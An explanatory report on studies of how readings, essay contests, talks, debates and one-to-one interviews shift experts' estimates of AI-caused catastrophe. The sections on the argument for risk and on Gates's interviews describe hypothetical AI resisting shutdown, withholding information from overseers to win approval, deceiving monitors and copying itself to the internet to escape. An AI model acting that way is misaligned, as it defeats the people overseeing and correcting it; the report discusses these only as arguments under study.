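# What Kinds of Communication Change Expert Minds About AI Catastrophe

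## What it means to change an expert's mind about AI catastrophe

Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether it could cause an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists an estimate of 99.9% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, 46% from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and 20% from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the same field, puts the probability at effectively zero, as Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*

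Discussion has done little to close the gap between skeptics and people concerned about AI catastrophe. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants for eight weeks of reading, online argument and video calls. The median skeptic began with a 0.10% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant with 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Misunderstanding does not seem to be the reason, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other in a larger forecasting tournament in 2022, despite four months of discussion and incentives to persuade.

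If both sides were weighing the same evidence, hearing each other's best reasons should have brought them closer together than it did. Perhaps no kind of communication changes such estimates much, or perhaps a conversation or a well-chosen demonstration would change them more than tournaments and organized debates do. To find out which, researchers need to define a change of mind fairly carefully and work out how to detect one.

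### The argument and the doubts

The case for expecting catastrophe starts with the systems that leading AI companies are trying to build, which would outperform people at nearly all intellectual work. Many AI safety researchers expect such systems to pursue certain intermediate aims, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goals are. They call this instrumental convergence. If developers cannot reliably give the systems goals compatible with human survival, people would be in conflict with something more capable than they are, and might not get a second chance to set those goals correctly. As a precedent, the concerned group in 2023 pointed to the many large mammals that died out as humans spread across the continents.

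Few of the skeptics in that project based their doubts on AI staying weak. Their median forecast gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, compared with 88% among the concerned. They doubted that such AI would lead to catastrophe, arguing that the world usually changes slowly, that killing every last human would remain difficult, and that societies respond to dangers as they appear. They also distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning about the future. Other researchers doubt earlier steps in the argument. Among the 111 AI professionals whom Field surveyed, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI. Only 27% thought that existing machine learning methods could produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which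 the survey defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of debates between opposing experts, traces the dispute over existential risk to two questions: whether people can keep advanced AI controllable as it develops, and whether they could recover from a failure.

### Who counts as an expert

No licence or exam defines an expert on AI catastrophe, so each research team sets its own criteria. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes the community policymakers defer to as an overlapping mix of computer scientists, technology executives and think-tank researchers. Field emailed people with at least a year of postgraduate experience in machine learning or one peer-reviewed paper, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The Forecasting Research Institute found its concerned participants through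 staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. A domain expert is therefore someone a given study chose for their knowledge of AI or another risk, and the study's criteria matter a good deal.

People who are skilled at building AI don't necessarily know the debate about its dangers. In Field's sample, 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The AI safety researchers were somewhat less familiar with the harder machine learning concepts. People who knew the term "instrumental convergence" were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. That may be true, but worry also leads people to read the literature, which would produce the same correlation.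 The 2023 skeptics also spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, and their risk estimates stayed close to 0.1%.

A superforecaster, unlike a domain expert, is a generalist with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions. The label comes from the Good Judgment Project, which gave it to the best performers in its forecasting tournaments. According to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, the questions in those tournaments looked from a few weeks to several months ahead. It is unclear whether that skill extends to forecasts about the year 2100. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. In the 2023 project, nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters and every concerned participant was a domain expert, so the two camps differed in training as well as in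 their views on risk.

### What a risk estimate measures

A risk estimate is the probability a person assigns to AI causing a catastrophe by a stated date. Public figures often leave out the date, and "doom" can mean extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Formal studies are stricter. The Forecasting Research Institute counted as an existential catastrophe either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" beginning before 2100. In such a collapse, annual world output stays below $1 trillion, or the population stays below 1 million, for at least a million years. A disaster that killed half of humanity but allowed a recovery would not count, so someone could dread AI and still give a low number.

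The number also lacks the support that most risk figures have. The annual risk of dying in a flood is a frequency, which anyone can compute from records. Many of the risks that matter are unique events with no such set of past cases behind them, as Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues point out, and there the figure expresses a judgment. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, add that an expert's calculation gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. Writing X for the disaster and A for the soundness of the argument, the full probability is

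P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

Suppose an argument implies that the risk of a disaster is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a mistake, in which case the risk would be 1%. The total risk is then about one in 10,000, nearly all of it from the possible mistake. Allowing for possible mistakes can also lower a high estimate that depends on a long argument. Two people may follow every step of a case for catastrophe, find no error, and still disagree because one of them trusts arguments of that type less.

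A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the main dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for cruxes that would mostly be settled by 2030. In its example, a concerned participant puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 25% and the chance of some other event at 20%. If that event happens, the participant's estimate of catastrophe falls to 6.2%; if not, it rises to 29.7%. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the two new estimates must average to the original 25%, because a person who expected to become less worried on balance would already have reason to lower the estimate.

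### Agreement, probability, intention and action

Studies of persuasion record at least four things, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. Agreement is the easiest to collect. Field asked people to rate statements, and the reading they had just finished, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that these risks are generally overstated. Some people evidently hold both views, and we can't tell from either rating whether they think the probability of catastrophe is 0.1% or 10%.

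A probability estimate is more exact, but it is a weaker guide to conduct than one might expect. One participant on the skeptical side in 2023 saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying. Stated intentions, such as a plan to read more or to switch research topics, are closer to conduct, but people can easily announce them without following through. Actions are harder to fake but also harder to interpret. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives estimates of 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, who quit Google in 2023 over fears about AI, and 10–25% for Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a company building some of the most advanced systems. The two men made opposite career choices despite similar estimates, presumably because they disagree about what someone with such an estimate should do.

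### Odds and log odds

Log odds are a suitable scale for comparing a change in a probability estimate of 0.1% with a change in an estimate of 20%. The odds of an event are p/(1−p), where p is its probability, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Probability | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 |
| 0.2% | 1 to 499 | −6.21 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | −1.39 |
| 21% | 1 to 3.76 | −1.32 |
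| 33.3% | 1 to 2 | −0.69 |

Suppose two hypothetical researchers, Ana and Ben, put the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.1% and 20%. Both accept that an experiment's result was twice as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that is not. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, each should double their odds of catastrophe, which takes Ana to 0.2% and Ben to 33%. If Ben moves only to 21%, he has treated the result as almost uninformative, only about 1.06 times as likely if catastrophe is coming. Both changes look trivial in percentage points, and Ana's (0.1) looks smaller than Ben's (1). But in log odds Ana moved 0.69 and Ben 0.06, so her change was about eleven times as large.

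The choice of scale affects how much two people or groups in a study seem to have converged. In the 2023 project, the gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points but only by about a twelfth in log odds, from 5.8 to 5.3. Log odds are a fairer measure of how far evidence or argument moved a belief. Percentage points are better for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because expected losses rise in proportion to the probability.

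### How the question shapes the answer

An experiment with the general public gives reason to doubt an assumption behind all of this, that people already have a probability in mind when a researcher asks for one. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, described it in an interview published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Several hundred people recruited online first gave a median 2% chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100. The researchers then went back to the same people, showed them eight or ten reference probabilities, including some very small ones, and asked for an answer in the form "one in X". The median fell to one in 30 million, a 600,000-fold drop that is far larger than the gap between the skeptics and the concerned.

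The second answer was not necessarily the more considered one. When the team removed the smallest reference probabilities from the list, several respondents picked the lowest number that remained, so they may have meant only "very unlikely". Asking for percentages can instead produce answers that are too high, since people rarely use percentages for anything below 1%. Karger gave the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said on a podcast that she had to be an optimist about AI-caused extinction and then put its probability at about 15%. As of that interview, nobody had tried the experiment on domain experts or superforecasters. The effect is probably smaller among them because they have more practice with such numbers and more settled views, but how much smaller is unknown.

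Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, makes a more basic objection, that a single probability represents ignorance badly. Suppose you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Judging from those faces, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. But you know only that at least one of the six faces has a star, which gives what Lohn calls a Belief of 1/6, and that at most four could, which gives a Plausibility of 4/6. Lohn would ask experts how certain they are that catastrophe will occur (C) and how certain they are that it will not (N), and assign the remainder to ignorance. The implied probability is C/(C+N). A skeptic with C = 0.0005 and N = 0.4995 gets 0.1%, while a concerned expert with C = 0.0005 and N = 0.0015 gets 25%. The two find the case for catastrophe equally strong, but the skeptic thinks much more is known against it.

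Lohn's figures are hypothetical, and nobody knows whether real disputants look like this. Experts have less practice with the alternative measures, and the several methods for combining them can give different results, as Lohn concedes. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends working with rough probabilities, arguing that decisions about risk cannot wait for better ones. Still, Lohn's example reveals a gap in most studies of persuasion. When someone's estimate rises, they may have found a new reason to expect disaster or lost confidence in an old reason for comfort, and researchers cannot tell which from the number alone.

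### How to judge a study of persuasion

Without a control group, a researcher cannot separate the effect of a message from the effect of answering the same questions twice. Field randomly assigned participants to read either one of three warnings about technology or a *WIRED* article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Any shift in the answers of those who read the article provides a baseline for the other groups.

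It also matters whether the researcher measured the change or asked people to report it. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, showed that people who are asked how their attitude changed often report its level instead. Someone who was equally worried before and after a talk may say that it made them more worried. Asking people what they would have thought without the information works better, because the usual question gets the direction of an effect wrong far more often. That finding still holds after a later correction, *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)*.

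When a study measures opinions before and after a message, the first round of questions may prime people for the message or make them want to appear consistent. They may also guess the hypothesis and try to confirm it, which researchers call a demand effect. These problems look modest in online surveys. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five experimental designs with over 12,000 participants and found that telling people the purpose of the study did not alter the results. *Repeated Measure Designs in Survey Experiments* discusses work by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, who found that asking beforehand improved precision without biasing the estimated effect. But results from anonymous questionnaires are limited evidence about video calls with an interviewer who plainly cares about AI risk, because politeness is stronger face to face.

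A change is durable if researchers can still measure it weeks or months after the communication. Field did no follow-up and lists this among the study's limitations. Surveying the same people repeatedly can show whether a change lasts, and it can also separate real revision from noise in their answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes this second benefit as an advantage of a standing panel of experts.

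Who took part can also affect the results. About 10% of the people Field emailed responded, and of the 111 who began the survey, 87 reached the final part. People already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond, as may people with a grievance against it. The 2023 project has a different problem because it recruited people because they disagreed strongly. Extreme answers are partly noise, so two groups chosen for such answers will tend to be closer together when asked again, even if nobody persuades anyone.

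Outside events can also change people's estimates during a study. Six concerned participants lowered theirs during the 2023 project, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. Other participants' arguments may have had little to do with it. The project had no comparison group that lived through the same weeks without the debates, so it could not measure how much of the drop came from the news.

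## Written arguments and talks

The simplest way to try to change an expert's estimate is to give them something to read. Field randomly assigned participants to read one of three short warnings or the *WIRED* control article. In an excerpt from "Of Myths and Moonshine", Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, summarized the worry that AI systems may not reliably pursue human aims. Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" warned mostly about other technologies, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" described a vivid near-future scenario. Participants rated the same nine statements about AI before and after reading.

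After participants read the texts, agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated fell slightly and agreement that researchers should be concerned rose slightly, but neither change was large enough to distinguish from chance. Aschenbrenner's scenario had about the same effect as the *WIRED* article. Field takes this as a sign that experts hold stable worldviews and may be defensive about them, but the experiment may also have been too small to detect an effect. About 22 of the 87 participants read each of the four texts, and their answers on the five-point scale typically varied by more than a point. Comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only a difference of about one point, which is a lot to expect from a text that takes less than five minutes to read. Comparing each person's answers before and after helps somewhat, but the experiment could still have missed a modest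 effect.

Participants rated Russell's excerpt the most plausible and convincing of the four, but their views barely changed. This is a reason to be cautious about an earlier pilot that measured only readers' opinions of the texts. In 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked roughly 28 machine learning researchers, drawn at random from authors at three major conferences, to read eight introductions to AI safety. The researchers rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

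Jacob Steinhardt's "More is Different for AI" ranked first, followed by a talk by Gates on what AI researchers think, an essay by Sam Bowman addressed to language researchers, and then pieces by John Schulman and Russell. Paul Christiano's talk scored lower, and an essay by Ajeya Cotra and a talk by Joseph Carlsmith ranked last, although people already worried about AI tend to admire all three. Readers said they wanted to hear from AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches and appeals to fear, and asked for empirical evidence instead of speculation. Some of Field's participants later made similar complaints. One objected that nobody can predict the future by extending a line on a graph.

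The ranking may help someone choose a first reading for a machine learning researcher, but it doesn't show which text would change that researcher's risk estimate, because nobody asked the readers for their estimates. A high agreement score may only mean that the text repeated what the reader already believed, and the best-liked pieces were also among those that emphasized existential risk less. Everyone read the texts in a set order, so the earlier texts may have affected the scores of later ones. The preferences also date from 2022, when there was much less of the evidence that readers asked for.

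### Familiarity and concern

If a short text does little, years of exposure to the research might do more. Field's survey seems to support this at first. Among participants who knew at least a fair amount about scalable oversight, meaning methods for controlling AI systems more capable than people, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI. Among the rest, 41% agreed. Familiarity with instrumental convergence went with a similar difference: 29% of those who knew the idea thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, against 41% of those who did not. (The survey's abstract puts the share who had even heard of instrumental convergence at 21%, but that is the share who claimed to know it fairly well or better.)

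The correlations between unfamiliarity and low concern are too weak to support Field's conclusion that the link is strong. The largest correlation between knowing a safety concept and any of the main beliefs was −0.30, for instrumental convergence and the belief that we can always turn AI off. This means about 9% of the variation in one answer goes with variation in the other. Familiarity with the concepts had almost no correlation with agreement that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

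Even a strong correlation would not show that reading causes concern. Worried people seek out the literature, and a person's job may explain both the worry and the reading. About one in ten of Field's participants were AI safety researchers, most of them recruited through a fellowship on AI safety. On the five-point scale, they rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated 1.57 on average, while academics rated it 3.27. People choose safety research partly because they are worried, and then learn its vocabulary at work. Combining them with academics in one sample produces a correlation between vocabulary and concern even if reading never changed anyone's mind. A correlation among the academics alone would be more informative. Random assignment is better still, but Field's randomized readings had no detectable effect. Reading also did little to change the minds of the skeptics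 in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, who worked through a set of readings before their debates.

### A long argument, premise by premise

Five minutes is also too short to test an argument that takes hours to follow. Carlsmith's 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, had superforecasters review the report and assign their own probabilities to the premises. They first worked alone, then questioned each other's views on a shared platform, and made their final updates in May 2023. Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, paid for the project. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares the superforecasters' probabilities with Carlsmith's.

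| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: people can build AI that plans and acts strategically at a high level | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives: they have strong reasons to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty: safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that people would still want to use | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures: unsafe systems seek power and do at least $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
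| Disempowerment: nearly all humans permanently lose power to them | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe: that loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall estimate for all six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' median estimates for the first three premises multiply to a 42% chance that all three hold, twice Carlsmith's 21%. For the last three, the product is 0.5%, one-fiftieth of Carlsmith's 25%. So these forecasters largely granted that AI would be powerful, tempting to build and hard to make safe, but disagreed with Carlsmith about what would happen next. The skeptics in the 2023 collaboration had similar doubts. Part of the gap is about ethics rather than prediction, because the last premise is that a world run by power-seeking AIs would be a catastrophe, and Carlsmith regards that as largely an ethical question.

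The way the question was asked also affected the answer. Multiplying the superforecasters' six median estimates gives about 0.2%, a fifth of their own overall figure. A group's medians need not multiply to its median overall estimate, but critics also warn that long chains of premises invite what they call the multiple-stage fallacy. People may forget to assume that all the earlier premises are true, or hesitate to give any single premise a probability close to 100%, so the result is too low after six multiplications. When asked more directly, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070. They gave a 40% chance that AGI would arrive by 2070, which implies a 2.4% chance of catastrophe by that route alone. The later end date accounts for some of the difference.

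Without the forecasters' estimates from before they read Carlsmith's report, we can't tell whether it persuaded them. There is better evidence on whether they persuaded Carlsmith, who had published an estimate before reading their objections. Carlsmith moved towards them "somewhat" but not heavily, because their written arguments had little effect, their skill on questions about the distant future was unproven, and Carlsmith's 5% estimate already made some allowance for thoughtful people who disagreed.

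Carlsmith's view shifted mostly because of the superforecasters' estimates themselves. Higher estimates would have made Carlsmith more confident of the danger, so lower ones had to lower that confidence at least a little. Carlsmith also suspected that much of the disagreement was over how much weight to give each consideration, which is harder to argue about than whether a consideration is relevant. If good forecasters are better at such weighing, their written reasons may not convey that advantage.

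### Essays written for a prize

Two funders tried paying for better arguments. The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced its contest in September 2022. The fund put the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control at 15% if AGI arrives by 2070. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead et al., 2022) offered $500,000 for published analysis that moved this figure down to 7% or up to 35%, and $1.5 million for moving it below 3% or above 75%. To check the fund's impartiality, a panel of superforecasters would review some of the entries and could recommend its own prizes.

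The top prize was harder for pessimists to win than for optimists, because moving the judges from 15% to 75% means multiplying the odds by 17, whereas moving them from 15% to 3% means dividing the odds by about 5.7. Neither shift happened. FTX filed for bankruptcy, the Future Fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead added a note that the prizes would very probably never be paid. The contest ended without a verdict on whether any essay had changed the judges' minds.

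Two comments below the announcement help explain why such essays might fail. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, had started writing a case for high risk but felt stuck because he didn't know which beliefs the judges' views depended on. He thought they had probably read the same arguments he had, so some other belief must explain the disagreement, and he couldn't address it without knowing what it was. A skeptical commenter called nostalgebraist objected that Open Philanthropy had already commissioned expert reviews of its reports on AI timelines and economic growth, and several were critical. The economist Dietrich Vollrath put the probability of AI-driven explosive growth at roughly zero. Yet Holden Karnofsky, a leader of Open Philanthropy, had come away believing more strongly that this could be the most important century in history. Nostalgebraist asked why outside experts should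 expect a new critique to do better.

Tom Davidson, who wrote two of the reports, answered that he had replied to every review and that nostalgebraist made the reviews sound harsher than they were. Some critics objected to false precision but did not say the estimates were too high. Both accounts can be true, because if a reviewer thinks the method is wrong and the author hears a request for wider error bars, they will each think they have dealt with the other's concern.

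Open Philanthropy took up the idea in 2023 with a smaller contest. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) promised $225,000 for six essays and said that two-thirds of the judging would depend on how far an essay changed a judge's beliefs. All the judges worked at Open Philanthropy. Before the contest, their estimates of existential catastrophe, given AGI by 2070, ranged from about 5% to about 50%, a tenfold difference among colleagues with access to the same research. The philosopher David Thorstad objected that a panel like this would probably reinforce the foundation's existing views. Schukraft, one of the organizers, shared the worry about groupthink but said that an outside judge could hardly report whether the staff had changed their minds, which is a sound reason to use staff judges if the aim is to measure whether essays persuade them.

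Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest drew 135 entries. One of the two first prizes went to an essay arguing from interest rates that financial markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years, and the other to an essay disputing an analogy between AI training and human evolution. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2023) told a reader who wondered how much less worried the foundation had become that he would not describe the winning entries as "collectively moving our views a ton". The winning entries were more skeptical than the judges because the contest had asked for challenges to the judges' views, so the list of winners is no evidence that the judges became more skeptical. Schukraft also noted that the judges had rewarded some essays for clearly stating a conclusion the judges rejected. He gave no new range of estimates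 for the panel, so individual judges may have changed their views slightly.

Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 award to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on the 2022 forecasting tournament, calling the report the best recent challenge to the foundation's views on AI. Like Carlsmith, the foundation seems to have found it easier to answer any one essay than to dismiss the fact that many careful people disagreed.

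### A talk at Harvard

Unlike an essayist, a speaker can respond to an audience's doubts on the spot. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics lecturer, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, for instance that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports anonymous polls of the audience taken before and after the event.

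Attendees were asked twice for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The question gave no end date, and respondents chose from seven ranges. Of roughly 180 attendees, 89 answered both times. Their median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range (midpoints 50% and 70%), which exaggerates the shift because the median can only jump from one range to the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one, and six chose a lower one. Average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

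People who knew least about the subject moved most.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject.) Before the event, estimates had no significant correlation with familiarity. Afterwards, the more familiar attendees gave lower estimates, so newcomers and self-described experts were further apart than before. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate Kestin's counterarguments. A simpler possibility is that the experts had already heard Soares's case, which would explain why eight of the ten did not change their estimates.

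Ten experts are too few to settle this, and only two of them moved down. Even if experts were as likely to move up as attendees who knew "a great deal", there would be about an 8% chance that none of the ten would do so. They also classed themselves as experts, and did so after the talk, when attendees whom Soares had surprised might well have underestimated how much they had known beforehand.

The study has larger problems as evidence of persuasion. One of its two authors was the speaker, and the other ran the conversation. It had no control group, and some attendees may have wanted to be agreeable after a friendly evening. Forty people answered only the first survey, and we don't know whether they left unconvinced. Kestin and Soares did not follow up with anyone, so the changes may have faded within days. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Its starting median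 was 50%, ten times the 5% AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023, though that question did not ask them to assume unimpeded development.

### The Munk Debate vote

The Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023 had advocates for both sides, whereas at Harvard only one side had an invited advocate. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark defended the claim that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed it. Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the claim and 92% said they were willing to change their minds, according to von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023). Afterwards 64% agreed, which Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records as a three-point win for LeCun and Mitchell.

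The three-point change is weak evidence. The voting system broke down at the end, according to von Wendt, and the organizers collected the final vote by email. Outsiders don't know how many people replied, or whether they resembled those who had voted at the start. The Soho Forum, a New York debating series, avoids comparing different groups by counting only people who vote both times. Voters can still game the result, as its director explains in *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results*, for example by pretending at first to hold the opposite view.

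It is also hard to tell from a swing how many people changed their minds. The three-point swing was a net change, though Munk Debates (2023) described it as only 3% of the audience changing their opinions. If 15% of the audience had switched to LeCun and Mitchell's side and 12% to Bengio and Tegmark's, the swing would have been the same, but more than a quarter of the audience would have changed their minds. Switching at equal rates also shrinks the larger camp, because it has more people to lose. If 9% of each camp had switched for no reason, agreement would have fallen from 67% to 64%, as it did.

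The vote did not record probabilities, so someone who went from 40% to 5% might still have agreed both times that AI poses a threat. For that reason, and because the two were three years apart, the vote is a weak comparison for the Harvard survey. The audience that heard one advocate moved towards him, while the audience that heard two speakers on each side ended roughly where it began. Newcomers may simply move towards whichever case they hear. If so, a good talk can raise or lower their estimates, but we would learn little from that about how an expert would respond to the same speaker.

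## One-to-one conversations with machine learning researchers

In a conversation, someone arguing that AI is risky can find out which step of the argument the other person rejects and spend the time on it. Vael Gates, who also ran the study of introductory readings, tried this with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. According to *Interviews*, the project's online archive, Gates picked 92 of them at random from researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, another large machine learning conference, and found the other five through recommendations. Each Zoom interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The invitations did not mention risks from advanced AI, so people with strong views on the subject had no special reason to accept or decline.

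PhD students were the largest group, with 38 people. The median age was about 30, and 87 of the 97 were men. Three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their designers intend.

### Two arguments and the replies to them

Gates began with open questions about the benefits and dangers of AI, then asked whether AGI, loosely defined as AI that could do every current human job, would ever exist. Gates followed with two arguments for concern.

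The alignment argument is that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates asked people to imagine an AI chief executive told to maximize profit without exploiting anyone or causing side effects. Engineers find it hard to express these wishes as a mathematical objective, and may still find it hard when such systems exist.

The instrumental incentives argument is that advanced AI systems will have reason to avoid being shut down, which is a case of instrumental convergence. In a hypothetical example, an AI executive notices that some of its plans fail because people switch it off. It needs their approval and they want a one-page memo, so it leaves out the information that might make them refuse.

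Of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument, 55 called it valid at some point, and 55 of the 91 who responded to the argument about instrumental incentives said the same of that one. These counts overstate how persuasive the arguments were, because they include everyone who ever agreed, even those who also disagreed. Fifty-eight people called the alignment argument invalid at some point, so at least 18 took both positions within the hour. The totals don't show whether each of them moved toward the argument or away from it.

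The most common objections to the alignment argument were that ordinary progress would solve the problem, that testing would catch failures before release, that designers would not choose a dangerous objective, that humans have alignment problems too, and that AI doesn't need to be perfectly aligned. Researchers mostly answered the argument about instrumental incentives by saying that designers would avoid creating them or that humans or other AIs would monitor the AI. Seventeen researchers were more worried about people misusing AI, and 11 thought humanity faced greater dangers from other sources. Russia invaded Ukraine while the interviews were under way, and several researchers mentioned it.

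In a talk at Stanford in June 2022, Gates described how they had answered some of these objections.

| Objection | Gates's reply |
|---|---|
| Humans have alignment problems too | Most humans have far less power than such an AI would, and their shared biology makes their values more alike |
| We could physically stop it | An AI that reasons as well as we do may expect this and copy itself to the internet |
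| Humans will oversee it | It may think better than its overseers and deceive them |
| We won't tell it that it can be shut down | It would work this out while dealing with the real world |
| Human creativity or biology is special, so AGI is impossible | Evolution produced human intelligence, and engineers are often more efficient than evolution |
| People would halt dangerous development | People are not good at stopping something with so much money and power behind it |

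Gates had less of an answer to the argument that ordinary progress would solve alignment. They doubted it, given who is building the systems and what those companies want, but said they found the argument confusing. The skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration later argued something similar. Gates also sympathized with people who said that nobody can foresee the failures of systems that are still several breakthroughs away. Someone worrying about alignment in the 1950s, without knowing about deep learning, could hardly have made much progress.

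In many conversations, the interviewer and the researcher first disagreed about whether AGI was possible. Researchers who thought it would never arrive were less likely to accept either argument, so an interviewer could spend most of the hour on that disagreement and barely discuss risk.

### What the researchers reported

Gates asked 58 of the 97 whether they had changed their mind about anything during the interview. Twenty-four said yes, 22 said no and 12 gave ambiguous answers. Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or very unlikely to have changed their minds, so the 41% who said yes is too high for all 97. If none of the other 39 changed their minds, the share would be 25%.

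What researchers said about AGI itself is better evidence of a change. Thirty said at some point that it would never happen, and nine of them also gave a time when it might. Four of the nine put it more than 200 years away, three put it 50 to 200 years away, and two expected it within 50 years. In the four transcripts that were checked, "never" came first, which suggests that these researchers had revised their view. The order is unconfirmed for the other five. Moving from "never" to "in more than 200 years" is a modest revision, and nobody gave a probability of catastrophe before or after the interview.

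In late July, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the participants and 82 replied. Forty-two of them (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to take new action in their work. Gates took the high response rate as a sign that the conversations had gone well. This is plausible, but the email also asked for permission to publish each person's anonymized transcript, which gave people another reason to reply.

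Newcomers to the topic may have been affected more. Almost all of the 12 who reported taking new action had never heard of AI alignment before the interview, and Gates had the impression that people who hadn't thought about AGI were more willing to revise their estimates of when it would arrive. The Harvard audience showed a similar pattern. But the correlation between having heard of alignment and taking new action was weak (−0.24), and the analysis tested many correlations without correcting for multiple comparisons. Prior knowledge was not clearly related to whether interviewees reported a lasting effect on their beliefs.

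### What a "yes" can mean

Respondents who reported a lasting effect had not necessarily become more concerned. Of the 47 follow-up respondents who had called the alignment argument valid, 21 (45%) reported a lasting effect, compared with 21 of the other 35 (60%). The difference could easily be chance, but if "lasting effect" mostly meant "I came to agree", we would expect a higher rate among those who had called the argument valid. Some skeptics may have just found the discussion interesting, or may have left with a better objection. Seven of the 19 follow-up respondents who had said in the interview that they had not changed their mind still reported a lasting effect.

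People who reported changing their mind at the time were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later (a correlation of 0.49 among 50 people). Gates concluded that an interviewer can learn something by asking people at the end of a conversation whether they changed their mind. The two answers are not independent evidence, though, because the same person gave both to the same friendly interviewer, and someone who said yes out of politeness the first time may well do so again.

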